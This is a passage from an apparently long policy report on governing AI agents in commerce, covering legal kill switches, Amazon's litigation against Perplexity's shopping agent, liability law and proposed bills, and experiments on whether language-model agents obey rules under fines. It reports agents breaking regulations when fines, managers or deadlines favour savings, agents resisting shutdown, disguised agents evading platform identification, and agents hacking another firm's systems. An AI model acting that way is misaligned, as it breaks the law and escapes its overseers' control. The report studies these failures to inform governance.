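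For example, the retailer's document might authorize its agent to buy goods worth up to $25,000 from approved suppliers. When the agent tries to act, software would evaluate the document along with the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply at that moment. A component called the legal interlock would return a verdict and keep a record. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority altogether, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

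This would help most with disputes about responsibility, because the record would show who authorized what before anything went wrong. It would be a weaker check on vague legal duties, such as a clause requiring "reasonable care", because a language model that interprets the clause can make the same errors as one that judges reports. The limits Blycha and colleagues list include participants who stay outside the system and the drafting of the documents. They also list empirical validation as an open question.

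A technical kill switch has to work even when the agent resists it. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA safety platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. Revoking such an agent's legal authority would not by itself stop it, but other firms would then have notice to refuse its orders.

### Exclusion at entry

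The bluntest control is to keep an agent off the platform entirely. Amazon has tried to exclude shopping agents in court and on its website. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from the site the following March, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

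On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order. The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that penalizes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court looked at how the data travel. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. It limited this conclusion to the evidence before it, and a product that works differently could lead to a different result.

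The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. On December 1, a judge cut part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

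The ruling makes it harder to use the anti-hacking law against the companies behind such agents, but platforms can still use contracts and technical barriers. On September 20, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and told shoppers that an unauthorized agent violated its conditions of use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* notes that those conditions bind the shopper, who accepted them, and not Meta. Amazon also uses robots.txt, a public file listing the pages automated visitors should avoid, to ask 99 named agents to stay off its whole site. But Meta publishes no name for Muse that Amazon could add, and compliance is voluntary anyway.

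Muse's visits look like ordinary customer sessions, which was one of Amazon's complaints. This shows a weakness in making registration a condition of access. If identifying an agent mainly helps the platform exclude it, deployers have a reason to keep it anonymous. They would have a better reason to register if identified agents could place larger or more frequent orders than unidentified ones.

A platform may also use its control over entry to keep out competitors. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, which would justify a security check. Perplexity says that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at advertisements. Both concerns could be real, and outsiders would find it hard to judge the platform's motive. Published entry requirements that any agent can meet, with a right to appeal a refusal, would make it easier to tell a safety rule from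 a way of protecting advertising revenue.

### The cost of checking everyone

Gates delay honest agents as well as dishonest ones. Most automatic checks are too quick to matter outside the fastest markets, but evaluation can take days. Holding $20,000 in escrow for ten days costs about $55 if capital costs 10 percent a year. That is small for one order but considerable for a seller that fills hundreds of orders on thin margins.

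Defenders reply that a delay can sometimes make a market fairer. If an exchange collects orders and executes them together at one price, a faster agent gains less from its speed. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, this rule changed slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. But the rule no longer protected slow traders when Claude agents read the news, so the benefit may depend on who is trading.

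Wrongly blocked orders are often a larger cost. A hypothetical platform handles 10,000 orders a day, of which 1 percent break a rule. A check stops 95 percent of the violations and wrongly stops 2 percent of the honest orders. If each violation costs buyers $400 and each lost honest sale costs $20 in profit, the check prevents $38,000 of harm a day and causes $3,960 of losses. If only 0.1 percent of orders break a rule, it prevents $3,800 of harm and causes $3,996 of losses. As with verifying reports, the value of the check depends on how common violations are.

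The European trading rules offer a partial remedy. A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. A marketplace could let a human reviewer release blocked orders in the same way. The honest seller would then lose time instead of the sale. The reviewer would be another person a dishonest seller could deceive or bribe, so the platform would need to record each release and later check a sample.

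Rules too vague for a program to check are harder to enforce. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes admitting only tasks whose requirements a machine can verify, which excludes open-ended creative work and exploratory research. This restriction would make a platform easier to police, but agents would take much of their business elsewhere. A program can check a precise rule, such as the certificate requirement, but sellers may follow its wording and defeat its purpose. For example, a seller can obtain a genuine certificate for one battery and ship a cheaper one.

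An agent can also follow every procedure and still serve its user badly. Chen and colleagues observe that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. They cite a September 2026 experiment by Hitzig and colleagues, described in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each offered a book, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. After the chat, the agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

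Anthropic says the agents traded well, but Chen and colleagues report that the 201 participants ended at 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable, on a measure based on the participants' own rankings. Agents' imprecise understanding of what their owners wanted caused 85 percent of the shortfall. Registration and rate limits could not have corrected that. Requiring owners to approve each swap might have, but they would have lost the convenience that makes people use an agent.

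Defenders of mandatory procedures can accept most of this, because they need only claim that a platform should block the violations a program can detect and leave the rest to other remedies. The marketplace would verify the certificate number and hold the payment, and a buyer who received a different battery would complain afterwards. Blycha and colleagues list residual liability under the common law among the limits of their system, since an act that passes every check can still injure someone who is entitled to sue.

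## The case for holding the people and firms behind agents liable

If a platform's checks fail to protect someone, the victim can sue or complain to a regulator, but only if a person or firm is responsible for the agent. Supporters of liability think that this person or firm is usually easy to identify. The deployer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and keeps its profits, while the developer trained the model it runs on. Both usually have assets and already answer to courts and regulators, so holding them liable doesn't require a new institution. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform, in July 2026, OpenAI was an easily identified potential defendant that could pay damages.

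Liability is supposed to make firms prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks and build protections before release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Suppose a retailer runs 200 selling agents whose false claims cause an average of $50 of harm per agent each month. Rewriting their shared instructions would cost $4,000 and stop the claims. If the retailer must pay for the harm, the rewrite would save it $10,000 a month.

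A similar calculation favors making developers liable too. Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, each expects to pay $100 a year for harm the model causes, and the developer could halve that harm by spending $200,000 on further training. The training would prevent $500,000 of harm a year. No single deployer would pay for it to save $50 a year, but a developer liable for all the harm would.

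There is little direct evidence yet that liability changes how firms build agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, points to computer security, where negligence law has pushed companies toward stronger testing and controls. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud law over its agents' conduct. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI responded by pointing out that it had slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. It may have done so for reasons other than liability, such as its reputation.

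### What deployers hand over

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task to save time or to use the agent's skills, but the agent knows things the principal doesn't and can choose how to do the work. *Governing AI Agents* applies this theory to an AI agent that a user tells to make $1 million on a retail platform, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, what the agent must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

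Liability gives the deployer a reason to settle these points. Suppose the battery seller's agent earns $1,500 a month under loose instructions but causes $800 of harm on average. Under tighter instructions, it would earn $1,000 and cause $100 of harm. A deployer that never pays for harm would prefer the loose instructions. One that pays for all of it would keep $700 under the loose instructions and $900 under the tighter ones, so it would choose the tighter ones.

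The deployer can make this choice without understanding the agent's reasoning, but it needs a rough idea of how much harm each set of instructions will cause. If the deployer did not expect the harm at all, liability compensates the victim but will not have influenced the deployer's choice.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but the law firm Dickinson Wright lists many existing rules that apply to them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract made by software can bind the user even if no human reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot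 and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. The battery seller would probably also fail if it tried to blame its agent.

Laws that require intent, such as the federal anti-hacking law, are harder to apply because a company may not have known what its agent was doing. Victims can instead argue that the company was negligent or that the agent was a defective product. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that the company's testing, monitoring or safeguards were inadequate.

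This does not always require evidence about how the model works. Anat Lior, another law professor Axios interviewed, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. A court might draw a similar inference from a false test certificate in a listing.

At the end of October 2026, the four United Kingdom regulators responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on AI agents. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reported that organizations that deploy agents remain responsible for complying with existing law. The statement is not new legislation. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators ask businesses to consider how consumers authorize an agent, who is responsible when something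 goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right. Firms may also lose customers when their agents make mistakes. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60 percent of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

A European Union directive on product liability, which takes effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. In the US, several states have passed laws on the most advanced models. Tam, in *United States*, describes California's law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The main federal measures on liability are still proposals:

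| Proposal | Who could be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective AI systems, and deployers that modify or misuse them | Bill, introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack computers | Bill, announced October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily | Proposal, October 2026 |
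| SAFE AI Act | Developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the anti-hacking law to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a buyer misled about a battery. However, it includes criminal penalties, and Murphy says that company heads could go to prison. That could deter an executive whose company has no money left to pay a fine.

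The SAFE AI Act's liability clause is broader because it covers actions that the developer did not intend, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains. It would suit cases in which an agent does serious damage that nobody intended. But the draft focuses on developers, so it would do less about a deployer that gives a well-behaved model reckless instructions. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another AI liability measure, the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

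None of these proposals is certain to pass. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of the Republican party, which prefer voluntary commitments by industry. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing in September that developers would take more care in how they train models if they knew they would be liable.

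### How much care is enough?

Regulators usually assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its business. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents weaken both assumptions. The firm sets the goal, but the agent chooses the method, and its explanation of that choice may not be true. One response is to treat the agent like an employee or a machine that the firm chose to use, though Reed and colleagues point out that the law does not make firms absolutely responsible for those either. A firm's responsibility depends on which risks it could foresee and what it did to prevent them.

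Regulators therefore find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure. A large fine looks unfair if a firm tested and monitored its agent but still published one false listing among thousands. Firms that expect this leniency need only show due diligence in practice, meaning reasonable efforts to avoid a violation, even though the written rule requires them to avoid violations altogether.

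Leniency also conflicts with the deterrence condition. If the regulator is willing to impose a penalty of only $300 for a false claim that earned $100, it has to detect at least a third of such claims to deter them.

A duty of due diligence can still work well if regulators define the precautions clearly. Regulators can ask for a firm's test results and monitoring records before anything goes wrong, so they can detect violations without finding each false listing. A firm that skipped the tests would have no excuse, and a heavy penalty would be easier to defend.

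A firm that owes nothing once it has taken the precautions the law requires has little reason to ask whether it should run an agent at all. Suppose that each year an agent earns its deployer $3,000 after the cost of those precautions, but still has a 1 percent chance of causing a $400,000 accident. The expected harm is $4,000, more than the agent earns. A solvent deployer would switch the agent off under strict liability, but would keep it running if taking the precautions freed it from liability.

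It is also unclear whose diligence matters. In the supply chain that Reed and colleagues describe, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Other firms may adapt the model before it reaches the business that runs it. That business knows the task but may never learn about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

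Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but would also hold suppliers to account according to what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer than placing all the responsibility on one firm, but it may be slower to enforce because each firm can argue that another was better placed to act.

### Contracts that move the loss

Even when a law makes one firm liable, a contract can pass the cost to another. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms normally can't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer. But if the customer has also agreed to indemnify the developer, or reimburse it for such claims, the customer ends up paying.

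Reimbursement by customers can undo the incentive that liability was meant to create. The developer in the earlier example would spend $200,000 on training to prevent $500,000 of harm. If its 10,000 customers reimburse it for every claim, the training saves it nothing.

Defenders of such contracts could reply that customers will demand a lower price or choose a safer model. That reply holds if customers can compare the models' safety, but Reed and colleagues observe that suppliers often don't disclose the risks they know about, probably for commercial reasons. A small business also has little power to renegotiate a large developer's terms.

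The comparison site Finder reviewed the public disclosures of five brokerage services that introduced trading agents for individual customers in 2026, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

| Service | Customer's responsibility | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Assumes all risk for the agent's trades | Separate account with its own money, and a notification for each trade |
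| Public | Decides whether a strategy is suitable and verifies the instructions | Approval of each agent before it goes live |
| SoFi (through Composer) | Makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Trading rules set in advance, which the customer can test on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Assumes full responsibility for trading activity | Separate sub-account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size |
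| Webull | Verifies orders and monitors positions | No separate sub-account described |

In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held, by its own account about $250,000. The bot wasn't using any of these services, but under terms like theirs the customer would bear a similar loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects American brokerage customers, would not cover that loss, because it replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, not money lost through an unwanted trade at a solvent broker.

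These terms leave the deployer liable, because the customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is its deployer. But they place the risk on someone who may have little money and no practical way to examine the agent. A separate account limits what the customer can lose on the agent's trades, but not the harm to other investors if the agent manipulates a price. An ordinary customer may be unable to compensate those investors.

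The broker is often better placed to prevent such harm, since it can reject unusual orders from every customer's agent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, expects firms to supervise their AI tools. But according to Finder, the regulator's rules were not written for outside trading agents. A congressional committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in June who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply.

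Some proposals would restrict these contracts. The AI LEAD Act would make a developer's unreasonable limits on its own liability unenforceable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to indemnify them.

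Moving the whole loss to the developer would give deployers less reason to prevent harm. A deployer might be able to prevent $1,000 of harm by spending $200 on reading its agent's listings before they appear, but it would save nothing by doing so if the developer paid for all the harm. A rule that voids indemnities should therefore leave deployers liable for harm they could have prevented.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

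Liability leaves it to the deployer to keep the agent lawful. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law should also place duties on the agent itself. In high-stakes settings, designers would have to build agents that are loyal to the person they serve but refuse to take illegal actions, even when that person wants them to. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen".

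Under older proposals of this kind, programmers would have had to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult a lawyer in a hard case. On the battery marketplace, it would refuse to cite a test that never took place, even if no one was likely to notice.

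O'Keefe and colleagues offer this as a complement to liability, especially where liability is weak. Their main example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. The argument also applies to an insolvent deployer, because a fine would have little effect on the deployer but its agent would still refuse to write the false claim.

Making the refusal reliable is difficult. Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained agents showed that an instruction to follow the rules is not enough, so someone would have to test how the agent behaves when breaking the law is profitable. Vague laws create the opposite risk, because an agent that refuses whenever the law is unclear would also turn down lawful work, such as describing a battery as "long-lasting".

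Deployers also need a reason to choose a law-following agent. If such an agent earns $50 a day and one that breaks the law more often earns $80, the deployer will prefer the second unless it expects the extra violations to cost more than $30 a day. Liability can impose that cost on a solvent deployer. For insolvent deployers, a platform could admit only agents that have passed a test of lawful behavior.

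### Defendants out of reach

Liability works poorly against pseudonymous, insolvent or foreign deployers, for whom Alston proposed bonds. Some scholars would instead create "algorithmic corporations" that victims could sue.

Defenders of liability can reply that such deployers are a minority. Most businesses that use agents have bank accounts, customers and a reputation in the places where they trade. On this view, it would be a mistake to design the whole system around the few without them, especially if that requires every honest seller to lock up capital.

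Even with liability, a minority of deployers whom courts cannot reach can cause most of the remaining harm. Suppose 10,000 agents trade on a platform, and courts can reach the deployers of 9,500 of them. Without liability, 10 percent of the reachable group and 30 percent of the unreachable group break the rules, for a total of 1,100 violators. If liability cuts the rate in the reachable group to 1 percent and leaves the other rate unchanged, 245 violators remain. The number of violators falls by 78 percent, but 61 percent of those left are out of the courts' reach.

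Some deployers may also make themselves unreachable to avoid liability, for example by running their agents through a shell company with no assets. If 300 did so and then behaved like the rest of the unreachable group, there would be 332 violators. Liability would still have prevented most of the violations, so the defenders' reply is a good reason to start with liability, but a weak reason to rely on it alone, particularly on platforms where anyone can open an account anonymously.

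Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that was not independently at fault could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer doesn't meet those conditions, the deployer could not seek dismissal on this ground. This would give deployers a reason to buy from developers whom victims can sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text would also require foreign AI providers to register.

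Registration would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. If a pseudonymous deployer then runs the model on a rented server, the law may not be able to reach either of them, and the nearest solvent company may be the one renting out the server. Lior thinks companies that host models may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to harm. But a hosting company may know little about what its customers' agents are doing, and watching them all closely would be expensive and intrusive.

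## Do AI agents respond to penalties as people do?

When courts cannot reach a deployer, any penalty has to work on the agent itself. Even a deployer who can pay rarely supervises each transaction, so it matters whether the agent considers a possible fine when deciding what to do. Experiments have produced mixed results. In one, a small fine led some agents to break a rule that they had always followed when nobody mentioned a fine. In another, fines reduced collusion where a written ban had failed.

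### A rule, a fine and an order of toner

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models each act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. The assistant's instructions were to find good value because budgets were tight, and an employee asked it which of five vendors should supply printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800. The two vendors with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered more slowly and had slightly worse reviews. Choosing a certified vendor would cost the company at least $2,400 more than choosing the cheapest.

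The researchers worded a state regulation on purchases over $1,000 in three ways. The command said such purchases required a certified vendor. The notice mentioned the regulation without stating a duty. The optional version added that the company could still use any vendor. The researchers combined each wording with four levels of enforcement.

The agents read only a verbal description of the chance of an audit, so the expected fines below use the researchers' approximations of 20, 50 and 80 percent. The last three columns show how often the agents chose a certified vendor, averaged over the twelve models.

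| Fine | Chance of an audit | Expected fine | Command | Notice | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | Not mentioned | – | 98% | 70% | 15% |
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 | 99% | 92% | 73% |

With no regulation in the prompt, no model chose a certified vendor more than 8 percent of the time. With the command alone, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 percent of trials.

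Adding the small fine to the command cut compliance from 100 percent to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 percent in Gemma 4. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B, stayed at 100 percent. The researchers ran most combinations 25 times, so a rate near 50 percent could be off by almost 20 points either way, which is far too little to explain these drops.

Apart from that first step, the results look like ordinary deterrence. Average compliance rose under every wording as the fine became larger and more likely. When the rule was optional, even the small fine raised compliance from 15 to 34 percent.

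### When a fine becomes a price

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine with a well-known result about people. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who picked up their children late from daycare, forcing a teacher to stay after closing time. They followed ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a fine and later dropped it, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. Lateness increased significantly when the fine began and did not fall when the fine ended.

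The title suggests one explanation, that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time, as they would pay a babysitter. Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. Parents may have been unsure how a center would react to repeated lateness, and they learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. This would explain why lateness stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, since parents would still remember what they had learned.

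The explanation based on information fits the toner experiment well. When a command states no penalty, the agent has to guess the consequences of breaking a state regulation, which could be serious. The small fine replaces that guess with an expected cost of $480, a fifth of what the company saves by ignoring the rule. Under the deterrence condition, an agent that minimizes its company's costs should break the rule. Even if an audit were certain, the fine would only cancel the saving.

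So the drop in compliance does not show that these agents respond to penalties irrationally, or that they had something like a conscience that the fine displaced. Deterrence theory has more trouble explaining why the five other models always obeyed the command, although disobeying it was cheaper.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the passage that stated the fine described an audit as unlikely, whereas in a daycare center the teacher who stays behind always knows who was late. Okamoto and colleagues did not include a version with an unlikely audit and no stated amount, which would have separated the effect of weak enforcement from the effect of a price. Unlike the daycare study, their experiment did not remove the fine partway through to see whether compliance returned.

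The wording tests give the price explanation mixed support. With the notice and the medium-sized fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64 percent of the time when the prompt called the payment a "fine" and 28 percent when it called it a "charge". This fits the price explanation, since "charge" sounds more like a price. But compliance was 60 percent with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial.

### Managers, peers and deadlines

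A large fine often failed to prevent violations when someone in the company wanted to save money, which suggests that agents did not break the rule only because the fine was too small. The following tests all used the notice wording.

In one case, the board of directors made cost its top priority, and its policy was that fines should not override savings when the expected fine was less than the extra cost of compliance. With the large fine, the expected fine was more than twice the extra cost, so agents following the policy should have chosen a certified vendor. But compliance averaged only 29 percent, compared with 92 percent without the policy, and five models complied at most 4 percent of the time. These agents seem to have followed the policy's emphasis on saving money without comparing the expected fine with the extra cost.

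In another test, the procurement director authorized the agent to use any vendor and promised to handle compliance questions. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 then never chose a certified vendor, whatever the fine. A human buyer might also have relied on the director's promise. This is a problem for regulators because a fine on the company may influence the agent less than a single note from a manager.

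News about other offices also had a large effect. With the small fine, average compliance rose from 45 to 80 percent when the employee mentioned that the Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. This is partly deterrence, since $4,800 is twice the stated fine and the story makes an audit seem more likely. When the employee instead mentioned that the Austin office had escaped an audit, the average fell to 30 percent, although the drop was statistically significant in only two models. A platform could easily use the first effect by telling agents about recent sanctions.

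Agents also responded to social pressure. With no fine, they chose certified vendors 94 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned that local groups were criticizing companies without certified suppliers. With the notice about the regulation, they did so about 70 percent of the time. Because the criticism carried no penalty, this result complicates the view behind the governance graph, that platforms can count on agents to respond to incentives but not to follow norms voluntarily.

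Deadline pressure reduced compliance the most. When the employee said a week was too long to wait for delivery, compliance under the small fine fell to 9 percent or less in every model. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what a user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

This test was harder than the others because neither certified vendor could deliver in time. The best response might have been to recommend no vendor and refer the employee to the legal department, but the researchers excluded answers that didn't name one. The result shows that agents put the deadline before the rule when they picked a vendor, but it probably understates how often they avoided a violation by not picking one.

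The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the rule or its enforcement in its answer. A deployer could therefore find most of these violations by reading its agent's answers, without investigating the purchases.

### Why one fine does not suit every model

Across the three wordings and four levels of enforcement, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent depending on the model. The models also failed under different conditions.

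| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Notice, small fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 8% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance depended on the rule's wording. With the small fine, it complied 92 percent of the time when the regulation "expects" companies to use certified vendors and 24 percent when it "recommends" this. Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive to the fine, but it did not simply compare costs. Under the large fine, a certified vendor was the cheaper choice on average, yet the model complied with the optional rule only 18 percent of the time.

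Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted these differences. Fines that a platform sets by testing one model could therefore fail, or even backfire, with another.

Engineers can build agents that respond to penalties more predictably. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) programmed agents in formal logic to choose the plan with the smallest penalty when they can't reach a goal without breaking a rule. In their simulated city, a self-driving agent receives two penalty points for rolling through a stop sign and three for failing to stop for pedestrians.

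Such an agent follows the designer's numbers even when they are badly chosen. Tummala and Inclezan's initial scale gave driving into a closed street the same three-point penalty as failing to stop for pedestrians, so they had to refine it. A language model may be less likely to treat those two acts as equally bad, but nobody can tell in advance how a given fine will affect its behavior.

### Punishment within a group

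People usually contribute more to the shared pot in a public goods game when they can punish one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose a version of the game that allows punishment. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, and each agent started every round with 20 tokens. The pot grew by 60 percent before the group shared it equally, so in a group of seven, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

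In each round, the agents first chose between a group without sanctions and a group with them. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
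| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of the five chose the group without sanctions more often than not. o3-mini avoided sanctions most at its lowest reasoning setting and never at its medium one, so more reasoning did not always make a model more likely to avoid them.

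An agent that avoids sanctions is still responding to them. One o1-mini agent said it contributed nothing because its group could not enforce cooperation, which suggests that a penalty might have changed its choice. The risk for platforms is that agents that can choose where to trade may prefer the place with the weakest enforcement.

The high contributions of models such as Llama-3.3-70B are also only weak evidence that punishment works on them. The group with sanctions also allowed rewards, and every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. GPT-4o agents cooperated fairly well with almost no punishment.

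Teo tested punishment without rewards in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Groups of four agents, running on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played ten rounds with and without the option to pay one token to take three from another player. This option raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20. The agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less with the option than without it.

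One reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more, which gives nobody a reason to contribute.

That explanation does not cover the 32-billion-parameter model, which mostly punished low contributors. Each extra token an agent contributed cost it 0.6 tokens, because 0.4 came back from the pot. If Teo's figures count punishment points, each extra token also reduced the agent's punishment by about 0.75 tokens. Contributing would then have left the agent slightly better off, yet contributions did not rise.

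These agents may have been poor at learning from earlier rounds, and an agent that barely adjusts to experience will not learn much from a penalty. In the game without punishment, people contribute less over time, but the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose. The largest model usually kept contributing even in a round that the prompt identified as the last, when cooperation could bring no future benefit. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round, so the failure to adjust may be a limitation of the models tested.

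### Why fines worked in the market experiment

In the Cournot experiment, fines and notices lowered the average collusion tier from 3.1 to 1.8, while a written ban left it almost unchanged. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not bind agents when breaking them is profitable. In the toner experiment, however, a written command produced 98 percent compliance even though obeying it cost $2,400.

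| | Toner order | Two-firm market | Public goods game with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule asks | Choose a certified vendor | Do not divide the market | No stated rule |
| Form of the penalty | Only described | Described and deducted from profit | Deducted by other players |
| Size of the penalty compared with the gain | 0.2, 1 or 2.4 times, on average | About 1.8 to 5 times, when imposed | Often unrelated to free riding |
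| Feedback | None in the main test | Notice every round | Contributions and earnings every round |
| Effect | Small fine often lowered compliance, large fine mostly restored it | Less collusion | No gain in cooperation |

The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation of the conflict is an inference. The difference between the two written rules is probably the easiest to explain. The vendor list showed which vendors had a certificate, so an agent could easily tell whether a choice complied. Firms in the market had no such label to go by. Even under competition, a firm would make more of one good than the other, and the ban did not say how uneven its production could be before it counted as dividing the market. An agent could therefore have broken the ban without realizing it. An earlier task with a detailed written rule had no violations, which fits this explanation.

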